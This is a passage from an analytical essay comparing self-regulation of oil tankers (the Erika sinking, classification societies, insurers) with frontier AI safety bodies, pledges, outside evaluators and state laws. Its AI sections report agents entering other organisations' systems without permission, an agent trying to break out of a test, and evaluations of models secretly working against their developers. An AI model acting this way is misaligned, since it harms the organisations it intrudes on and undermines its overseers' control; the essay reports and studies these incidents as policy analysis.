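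RINA's inquiry pointed to a small structural failure or leak low in the hull, and RINA said it believed it had acted correctly. But it hadn't gathered information about the Erika's sister ships, all of which had suffered structural problems, MarineLink reported. Even if the Erika's owner wasn't candid, RINA could have learned from those ships by asking the other societies or the ships' owners, provided they shared what they knew.

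### Who paid the inspectors

The Erika's owner paid RINA to classify the ship, and RINA also certified that the ship and its manager had a proper safety system. Malta, the flag state, had delegated the issuing of its certificates to the same society. When Malta had the ship checked separately in May 1999, the owner also paid the company that did the work, so the owner was paying for all of these certificates and inspections.

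Other inspectors didn't depend on the owner for their fees, but they couldn't see the corroded steel. Port inspectors visited at least once a year and detained the ship twice. They never examined its internal structure thoroughly, because the ship was usually loading or unloading, which made it hard to enter the tanks. An officially "extended" inspection in Sardinia covered only the ship's certificates, but it still cancelled the priority that Norway had requested for further checks.

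Oil companies inspected the Erika seven times in its final year. Their inspectors were conscientious, and some spent ten hours or more aboard, but they didn't inspect the structure. They mostly repeated what the captains told them about the ballast tanks. BP's inspector did notice that the ship's records showed a 26 percent loss of thickness, and refused to approve the ship unless the owner fixed a list of faults. Shell would let the ship load at its terminals but considered it too old to charter.

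The owner could still find customers. Total chartered the ship four times in 1999, including for its last voyage. Heavy fuel oil doesn't need very clean tanks, so it tends to travel in old ships. Of the ships that major European operators used for such cargoes, 49 percent were more than 20 years old. The CPEM concluded that the most polluting oil products travelled in the least safe ships.

Part of this may be due to societies competing for fees by being lenient. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* reported complaints that it was too easy to "class-hop", or switch societies, and that many owners did nothing about safety until a society threatened to withdraw their class. A society that withdraws class loses a customer, possibly to a rival. The CPEM seems to have had this in mind when it wrote that the ship's "socio-economic context" undoubtedly limited what the societies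 could do.

But the Erika only partly fits this explanation. Bureau Veritas had demanded repairs, and RINA had at first turned the ship away. RINA's worst decisions came later, when it accepted a thin deck and then allowed several weeks for measurements it should have made immediately. A society with no competitors might have made the same mistakes through poor judgment. Competition would still have made strictness more expensive, because RINA could expect an owner who had already used three other societies to consider a fifth.

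The insurers didn't correct these mistakes. One insurer covered the loss of the Erika itself and a London P&I club covered damage to others, and both kept covering the ship until it sank. If they relied on its class, they relied on the judgment of a society that the owner had chosen and paid.

RINA became much stricter after the disaster. In the first three months of 2000, it withdrew class from 22 ships, totalling 394,100 gross tons, because their owners couldn't or wouldn't meet its standards, according to MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000). This shows that a society can withdraw class, its main penalty, when its own reputation is at stake. It also suggests that RINA had been classing some ships it should have rejected earlier.

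Bureau Veritas called for tighter structural checks between the main surveys. These would have addressed the Erika's corrosion more directly than another rule on changing classification societies, since the transfer rules had already required a full survey and the corrosion got worse afterwards. A German association of ships' officers wanted the societies to be liable for accidents, and France did sue RINA over the pollution. Liability would give a society a financial reason to be strict, which might outweigh the fee it could lose. But if damages were too unpredictable, societies might refuse sound old ships.

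### Tankers outside the system

More tankers have been sailing in recent years with doubtful insurance, or none, to evade sanctions. They are only part of the roughly 10 percent of tonnage outside the International Group, since shipowners can also buy sound cover elsewhere. But they show how much the clubs' power depends on others insisting on good insurance, because an owner who can find cargoes and ports without a club's cover has no reason to fear losing it.

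These owners are avoiding sanctions rather than safety rules, so some of their ships may be in decent condition. But the owner of an old tanker on such a route is under less pressure to repair it. The clubs also have less reason to monitor the ship, because they don't share the cost of a spill from a ship that none of them insures.

The people on the coast could be left with that bill. A company that owns a single ship has little to pay them with after the ship sinks. The Erika was insured, but its investigators couldn't be certain who controlled the company that owned it. Port states can turn away ships without good insurance, but they can't do much about a tanker that passes their coast on its way to a less demanding port.

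If governments make insurers refuse ships that break sanctions, they push those ships beyond the insurers' influence. The sanctions may still be worth it, but they make club membership less necessary for some owners, which weakens the clubs' influence over safety.

### Do insurers make good regulators?

Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers can improve safety. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers could regulate some risks better than governments do. An insurer collects data on losses from many customers and, unlike a government inspector, loses money if it misjudges a risk. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer also gains from every accident it prevents.

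Insurers can offer a discount for a precaution instead of requiring it, and the customer can then decide whether the precaution costs less than the discount saves. In a shorter version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue mention that car insurers often take 20 percent off for a device that helps police find stolen cars. Insurers also developed many of the fire codes that builders and lawmakers later adopted, and pollution insurers sometimes hold customers to stricter standards than the law does. The article's strongest evidence is that workplaces seem to become safer, especially at larger firms, when insurers adjust an employer's premium to its own injury record.

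Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the dispute and sets a demanding test of whether customers take more care than they would without insurance. Suppose a firm would spend 10 on safety if uninsured but only 4 if insured, and its insurer's inspections raise this to 8. The inspections have made the firm more careful, but it is still less careful than it would have been without insurance.

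Abraham and Schwarcz also think competition discourages insurers from preventing losses. An insurer may pay to make a customer safer, and a rival may then offer that customer a cheaper policy. Insurers that want to grow may charge too little for risk. Some help customers avoid liability rather than harm, for example by having them tick boxes or hide damaging information.

The clubs' pool reduces the first of these problems. If a club persuades an owner to repair its tankers and the owner then moves to another club in the Group, the first club still benefits because a large shared claim is less likely. But it no longer benefits from preventing claims below $10 million, which each club pays alone.

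Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further than Abraham and Schwarcz and suggest that insurers may want some risks to persist, because nobody buys cover against a danger that no longer exists. This seems unlikely in a mutual such as a P&I club, because the shipowners who own it also pay its claims and would gain nothing from selling themselves more insurance.

According to Trout, even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in insurance doing well, but he also reports many failures.

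The size of the loss matters too. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. He also reviews research on pollution insurance, which seems to have made firms more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes made them less careful about small, frequent pollution or helped only slightly. This is encouraging for tankers, although some of the studies he cites concern underground tanks at fixed sites, which are much easier to inspect than a ship at sea.

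Trout also finds that insurers with little competition tend to invest more in prevention, because they keep more of the benefit. Shipping insurance comes fairly close to this situation, with twelve clubs that share large claims and cover 90 percent of tonnage. But where courts judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, a dominant liability insurer may prefer to keep the industry's standards low, since higher standards would expose more of its customers to lawsuits. The International Group represents the clubs before governments and international maritime bodies, so it could argue for standards that suit its members.

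Shipping does worst on pricing by risk. The clubs have plenty of claims data and know that passenger ships cost them more than tankers. But past claims are a poor guide to the risk of a ship like the Erika, whose structure weakened over years while its name and apparently its owners kept changing. By the time corrosion causes an accident, the owner who neglected the ship may have sold it.

To set a ship's premium according to its corrosion, an insurer needs someone to inspect the tanks. This is harder than inspecting a nuclear plant, where NEIL can send its own engineers, because a ship moves and its tanks are often full or in use when it is in port. The insurer can send an independent surveyor when the ship is empty or in a repair yard, which costs money and delays the ship, or it can accept the opinion of the classification society, which the owner pays.

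## Frontier AI: the industry's own safety bodies

A frontier AI developer that ignores its industry's safety arrangements has so far had little to lose, unlike a shipowner who loses class. Those arrangements are the Frontier Model Forum, which is already operating; the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA); and two joint pledges from the autumn of 2026. The pledges followed incidents that summer in which AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out computer tasks with little supervision) entered other organisations' systems without permission.

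### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum is a non-profit that publishes guidance on testing and protecting the most capable models, funds research and runs a private channel for warnings.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires it to publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years. These entry requirements are sensible and stricter than those of Responsible Care, which admitted any member of the trade association.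 But they don't include inspections of existing members or a procedure for expelling one that stops meeting them.

The Forum also has little money for inspections. Its revenue in fiscal 2025 was $3 million (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025), less than 3 percent of INPO's budget. The comparison is a little unfair because INPO has far more sites to visit, but $3 million wouldn't pay for many engineers who could examine a frontier model. The Forum's six board members work for the member companies, most of them in policy or public affairs. Unlike the chief executives on INPO's board, who can order a plant to change what it does, a head of policy probably can't order a research team to delay a model.

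The Forum's most useful work so far may be its research funding. It manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the four founders and several philanthropic donors. One grant paid for a 322-question test that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Developers outside the Forum can also benefit from such a test.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A May 2026 Forum brief distinguishes such sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority within a set time about something that has already gone wrong. INPO requires its members to do both, so the Forum's agreement is narrower. A Forum member could apparently honour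 the agreement by warning the others about a new way to trick models, without mentioning an accident in its own laboratory.

Members may well share more with one another than the agreement requires. The channel is private, as Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, noted in testimony that June, so outsiders can't know whether they do.

### Pledges in Washington and Paris

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

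1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't set qualifications for the auditors either.

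The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that breaks a public promise. That would give the Accord some force, although an agency would first have to decide what counts as a "robust" control. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump didn't mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

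On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also aim to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier to see which companies have done nothing, but they don't help anyone judge whether an audit was any good.

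The second pledge came from a remote meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened on 9 November. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. They promised to disclose known risks and plan how to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The participants also supported independent evaluations covering misuse and loss of control, with the less sensitive results going into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

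The directory is the most interesting part, because the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits. If the directory ever appears, outsiders could compare developers in a way that nobody can compare American nuclear plants. But somebody has to decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and a developer would have a reason to claim that its worst results are.

### How Hassabis's plan became SAFA

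The most ambitious proposal came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator that stockbrokers must join by law. The industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a body that would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any developer whose model scored above certain thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab" and share new models with the body up to 30 days before releasing them. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been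 shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Fortune (2026) gave the review period as at least 30 days. The difference matters because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer in a hurry could hand over its model shortly before launch.

Developers had a selfish reason to like the plan, since published tests would be more predictable than a sudden government order, as TechCentral pointed out. In June the US government had put two new Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide for two weeks. Within a day of Hassabis's essay, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan, though xAI's Elon Musk called it only a good starting point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something tougher, a federal agency that could block releases from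 its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Hassabis told Axios that his talks with the administration had gone well and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. But the White House never issued the executive order it had drafted. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 writes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the order stalled because of public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two accounts could both be true, since Huang informally advises Trump.

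The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved. The three companies may already have been talking by then. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates their discussions to before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow down together. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they now planned to go ahead without government oversight.

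| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The SAFA plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Federal government | None, though some company representatives hope for a link later |
| Testing before release | The body, with federal agencies | Outside organisations with SAFA's support; the planners hadn't decided whether SAFA would also test |
| Power over a developer | None at first; later a compulsory test for the US market | Not set out |
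| Who is covered | Any developer of a frontier-class model, from any country | Not settled; Meta and many open-weight developers not expected in the first round |

SAFA would also set guidelines for reporting incidents, qualifications for independent auditors, and rules on what developers' existing promises mean in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Clarifying those promises could be valuable, because it is hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise when its meaning is unclear.

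The plan no longer has the legal backing that made FINRA a promising model. Without the compulsory test and the federal overseer, SAFA would be more like the early Responsible Care program than like FINRA, although it would have better auditors than Responsible Care did.

The White House's demand for consensus makes this worse. Consensus had already weakened API's standards for offshore oil. The government will apparently act only after the AI industry agrees, and Zuckerberg opposes the whole idea. A developer that dislikes regulation can therefore delay it by continuing to disagree.

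SAFA apparently didn't exist as of early December 2026. A few unreliable websites claimed in early October that it had launched, but its founders were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027. They had discussed candidates to lead it, some of whom had not yet been approached.

### Who can stay outside

Membership varies by arrangement. In the table, "unclear" means that the company was not named by Libnanews, which identified only four of the seven companies in Paris.

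| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Paris call | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planning it |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Planning it |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Unclear | Undecided |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not expected in the first round |
| xAI | No | Yes | Unclear | Undecided |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Unclear | Undecided |
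| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes | Undecided |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (China) | No | No | Unclear | Undecided |

Staying outside the Forum doesn't seem to have hurt xAI. In July 2026 it was the only major frontier developer that wasn't a member, according to TechCentral, yet two months later its executives signed the Accord at the White House alongside executives from the Forum's members. xAI presumably missed some warnings on the Forum's private channel, but it could still release its models and sell access to them.

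Meta's position shows how little membership demands. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the Accord, yet Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and thinks each company should answer for its own products, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). His view is consistent with Meta's memberships, because the Forum and the Accord let each company run its own checks, whereas SAFA might eventually judge them.

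Hassabis expects prestige to attract members, because being tested would show that a laboratory matters. That prestige could attract a company that wants business customers to trust it, but it would matter less to one that is already famous or that attracts users by having fewer restrictions.

Open-weight developers are harder to bring into a safety body. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A body that tests models before release could still catch a problem, but after release nobody can recall the copies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn against concentrating on the largest developers. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that open-weight models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. So a body made up of the largest companies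 could miss much of the danger, as the Center for Offshore Safety missed the smaller oil companies.

Most Chinese developers are outside these bodies too. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to frontier models from any country, but he doesn't explain how an American body would make DeepSeek or Zhipu submit theirs. A compulsory test for the US market would pressure Chinese companies that sell there, but it would do little about models that Americans can download for free, and even less about their use elsewhere. Tankers that trade outside the insurers' system pose a similar problem.

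The threat of expulsion is just as weak. The Forum's membership criteria don't mention expulsion, the two pledges carry no sanctions, and SAFA's founders haven't set out its powers. An AI developer appears to have almost no chance of being expelled and almost nothing to lose if it is.

Having few members also makes expulsion difficult. FINRA can expel one of its 3,200 members with a negligible loss of fees. If the Forum expelled one of its six, it would lose a large part of its income and would no longer know what that company was building. SAFA might start with three members, and it would be unlikely to survive expelling Google.

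Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because ignoring them was costly. A standard that companies are free to ignore is in his view merely a suggestion, according to TechCentral. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents before it had any serious penalties, which suggests that voluntary bodies can achieve something. But it probably worked best where safety measures saved companies at least as much as they cost, and delaying a profitable AI model usually costs a company more than it saves.

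SAFA may be able to gain influence less directly, through its plan to set qualifications for auditors. Every company that signed the Accord needs an external auditor, but the Accord doesn't say who qualifies. If the White House or large customers came to trust only auditors that SAFA had approved, Meta and xAI would need those auditors whether or not they joined SAFA. SAFA's founders would then have some control over who inspects their competitors, and the competitors would certainly object.

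### Safety body or cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but wants to know who will write them and whose interests they will protect. The Cato Institute makes a milder version of this complaint about the Accord, saying that smaller companies had no say in the rules its signatories agreed, which may one day govern everyone.

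Hassabis's proposal contains a partial answer. Start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier would be exempt, any developer could earn the frontier label by reaching the benchmarks, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defends coordination more generally. He argues that the public gets frightened when competition seems to leave no time for safety, so companies should coordinate to make sure there is enough time for it.

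The exemption protects small companies only while they stay small. A start-up that catches up with Google would have to pass tests that Google helped design, because Hassabis wants the body to develop its first evaluations in consultation with the leading laboratories. He also wants it to write its own secret tests later, which would reduce the problem, and independent control of the board would reduce it further. But these safeguards come from the July proposal, and SAFA's founders haven't committed to all of them.

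The risk of a cartel depends on what the companies coordinate. Warning one another about a weakness in their models benefits customers and barely harms competition. But if they agree to release models more slowly, they are restricting what they sell, which is what antitrust law exists to prevent. Hassabis's essay allows for the body to coordinate such a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. A slowdown might be worth having, but it would also give the leading companies time to earn more from the models they have already built.

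Developers might therefore want a waiver from antitrust law before they make such an agreement. The chairman of the FTC, which helps enforce that law, has expressed doubts about granting one. Without a waiver, the companies' lawyers will probably steer SAFA towards technical standards and away from anything that affects when a member may release a model. Those standards could still improve testing, but they wouldn't reduce the competitive pressure that makes each developer reluctant to delay a release.

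Dropping federal oversight has weakened the developers' reply to Gomez. A firm that FINRA expels can appeal to the SEC, but a start-up that failed SAFA's tests would have no comparable body to appeal to. For now it wouldn't need one, because failing would have no legal effect. This lack of power makes SAFA less dangerous to competitors but also less useful for safety, and the developers can't make it more useful without making it more dangerous to competitors again.

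### When the public found out

Developers' conduct in 2026 is better evidence of their candour than their promises are. The best-documented case began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it give the dates.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) covers the next disclosure. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reports Anthropic's fourth incident, and the Associated Press (2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure about American government websites.

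| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations during tests | From April | Not established | Not established | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | Not established | Not established | Not established | Early September |
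| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | Not established | Not established | By 25 September |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, so OpenAI can't have been hiding its role during those days. Its monitoring had failed, and a duty to report incidents wouldn't have helped until somebody at OpenAI noticed one. The detailed reports came on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. That isn't necessarily slow for a full investigation, and OpenAI may have admitted its part earlier.

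Anthropic's case is less clear. Its disclosure came more than three months after the earliest of the tests in question. Matias and Zhang write that after the OpenAI incident, developers quickly found similar cases that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The public dates do not show whether Anthropic was late to discover its cases or late to disclose them. If it found the intrusions in late July and announced them within days, it was candid but had monitored its models poorly. If some employees had known since the spring, it was not candid.

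The disclosures show how much one company's bad news can help the rest. Developers heard what had happened at Hugging Face, searched their own records and found problems they might otherwise have missed. Safety bodies exist to make this routine, but here the search followed a public scandal, and the first announcement came from the victim. Members of the Forum may also have warned one another privately, but if so, the warnings came too late to prevent the embarrassment.

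Developers also had a selfish reason to come forward once Hugging Face had. Any organisation they had entered might have discovered the intrusion and announced it first. Fear of exposure can therefore lead companies to disclose some incidents without any industry body, but only incidents that outsiders could detect. It gives a company no reason to report that an agent tried and failed to break out of a test, which is the sort of near miss other developers would learn most from.

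Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them. Executives wanted to speed up testing, according to emails the newspaper saw. An industry body that learns only what management chooses to share would also have missed these concerns.

California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The 80 may include many minor events. But if the number is roughly right, the public timeline covers only a small part of what went wrong.

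GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies whose systems the developers' agents had entered. Existing legal duties to report incidents in several places didn't bring them to light, and as far as outsiders can tell, neither did the Forum. Altman said in September that the industry should have a "great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents. The industry then had no common rule about what to report, to whom or how soon, and SAFA's guidelines would be the first attempt to write one.

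### Evaluators inside the laboratory

On 12 September Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, without waiting for competitors to do the same. Altman promised to match this. OpenAI later signed agreements with four organisations, and it also counts these agreements towards its commitments under the Accord.

- Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the existing safeguards would notice. It can use some unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged.
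- METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI is still training them. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.

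This could be much better than an annual audit. At Davis-Besse, INPO's evaluators relied heavily on the staff's own records. An evaluator with access to source code, training data and monitoring systems can check what employees say and follow a problem as it develops. OpenAI says it will also let evaluators talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

OpenAI still selects the evaluators and decides what each needs to see. Under the Accord, the developer also hires and pays its external auditor, as The National Law Review points out. Like the owner of the Erika choosing a classification society, an AI developer could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Because there are no common standards, it could do so without obviously breaking its promise.

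Refusing payment from developers doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR has traditionally relied on donations rather than payments from the companies it evaluates, but it can't evaluate an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. A developer might withdraw that access after a harsh report, which could be worse for a research group than losing a client.

The developers could instead each pay a fixed share into a fund that chose an evaluator for each company, so that no developer could dismiss its own evaluator. They already pay jointly for research through the AI Safety Fund. SAFA could run such a scheme, provided the people assigning the evaluators had no stake in the result. Avoiding conflicts of interest would take some care because the field is small. The planners' list of possible scientific advisers included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano,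 who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but SAFA might have to approve METR as an auditor and would approve OpenAI's auditors.

Who controls the publication of audit reports matters at least as much as who pays for the audits. The Accord sends audit reports to a committee of independent directors and doesn't require anyone else to see them. INPO's reports are also confidential, but the plant's insurer sees them, so a utility can't simply ignore a bad one. An AI company's directors could insist that problems be fixed, and some probably will, but they also answer to shareholders who may want the next model released on time.

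OpenAI has promised public reports from its evaluators. The reports' value will depend on whether the company can delay them or remove more than security details and trade secrets. A reasonable compromise would let a developer cut specific passages but require the evaluator to state publicly how much the developer had cut and whether the cuts changed the conclusions. That would keep dangerous details private while preventing the developer from making an unfavorable report look favorable.

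Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look, which is why the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of staff who dealt with outside evaluators matters. Colleagues who don't know why someone was dismissed may decide it is safer to answer only the questions they are asked, even though a dismissal doesn't show that the employee told an evaluator too much. The inspectors who got tip-offs in Braithwaite's fieldwork had legal powers, whereas an evaluator who is there at the company's invitation can't offer employees much protection.

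## Frontier AI: what the law requires

As of December 2026, large AI developers have legal duties in the European Union and California, and they will have more in New York and Illinois from January 2027. Most of these duties are to write and publish safety plans and to report serious incidents. None of the American laws sets a safety level that a model must reach, and no American agency has a general power to keep a dangerous model switched off, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can keep a reactor shut.

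The three state laws have the same basic structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to companies that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power, and most duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties and dates.

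| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
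| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers, with a few duties for smaller ones | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus registration with the state | Attorney General and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
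| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Independent auditor and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

European fines can be much larger than American ones. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million under the EU Act, or 3% of its revenue. A repeat violation in Illinois would cost it at most $3 million, or 0.015%.

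### Following a plan and being safe

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework describing how it will assess and control catastrophic risks. If it ignores the framework, the Attorney General can sue. The *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) lists failing to follow the framework among the violations that carry the $1 million penalty, along with failing to publish a required document or report an incident.

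This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, but it lacks the step in which a public authority approves the firm's rules. A developer can limit its obligations by promising little at the start or by weakening its promises later. The Illinois law, for example, lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Publication should discourage some developers from weakening their frameworks, since journalists and rivals would notice, but a company willing to take the criticism can do so legally.

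The Illinois audit has the same limit. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so, and could therefore find that a company followed a weak plan perfectly. Certification of Responsible Care members worked similarly and had no clear effect on their accidents. The audit should still catch a developer that publishes an impressive plan and ignores it, which outsiders can't easily detect today.

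The EU Act goes further by requiring the companies behind the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. A company that faithfully follows a weak plan could therefore still be breaking the law. A code of practice fills in the details, and signing it makes it easier for companies to show that they comply. Companies that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, have to show it some other way. These rules are the closest thing frontier AI has to a regulatory floor, but the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, and it is not yet clear how much risk reduction is enough.

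An audit's reliability depends on the auditor, and two Californian bills dealt with auditors directly. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from 2027, limited their conflicts of interest and given the public a way to report misconduct. As of December 2026, neither bill imposes any duty on developers or auditors.

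SB 813 would have let a safety body withhold something valuable from developers, which SAFA can't do. But if several bodies had competed for developers' fees, a developer could have shopped around for an easy certificate, as shipowners did with classification societies. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a law passed in Virginia this year instead requires officials to study whether a system of licensed auditors would work.

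### Federal orders and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government has considered several kinds of oversight and has made almost none of it compulsory. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order that asked developers to share powerful models with the government up to 90 days before release. The order was voluntary and had no penalties, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worried that the review could one day become compulsory, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

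Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. It sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and asks developers to work with the government on models that cross a threshold. It also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

A stronger proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft, appeared in July. It called for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as FINRA does (Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*). It was partly a response to developers' complaints that the government was intervening unpredictably. The White House's draft order for such a body had stalled by August, and Trump chose the voluntary Accord instead.

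In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes what the June draft asked of large developers:

- They would have to publish a safety plan and disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model.
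- Licensed auditors would check every six months whether they followed the plan, with full access to their records, staff and systems.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day each, so a developer that held out for three months might owe about $90 million.

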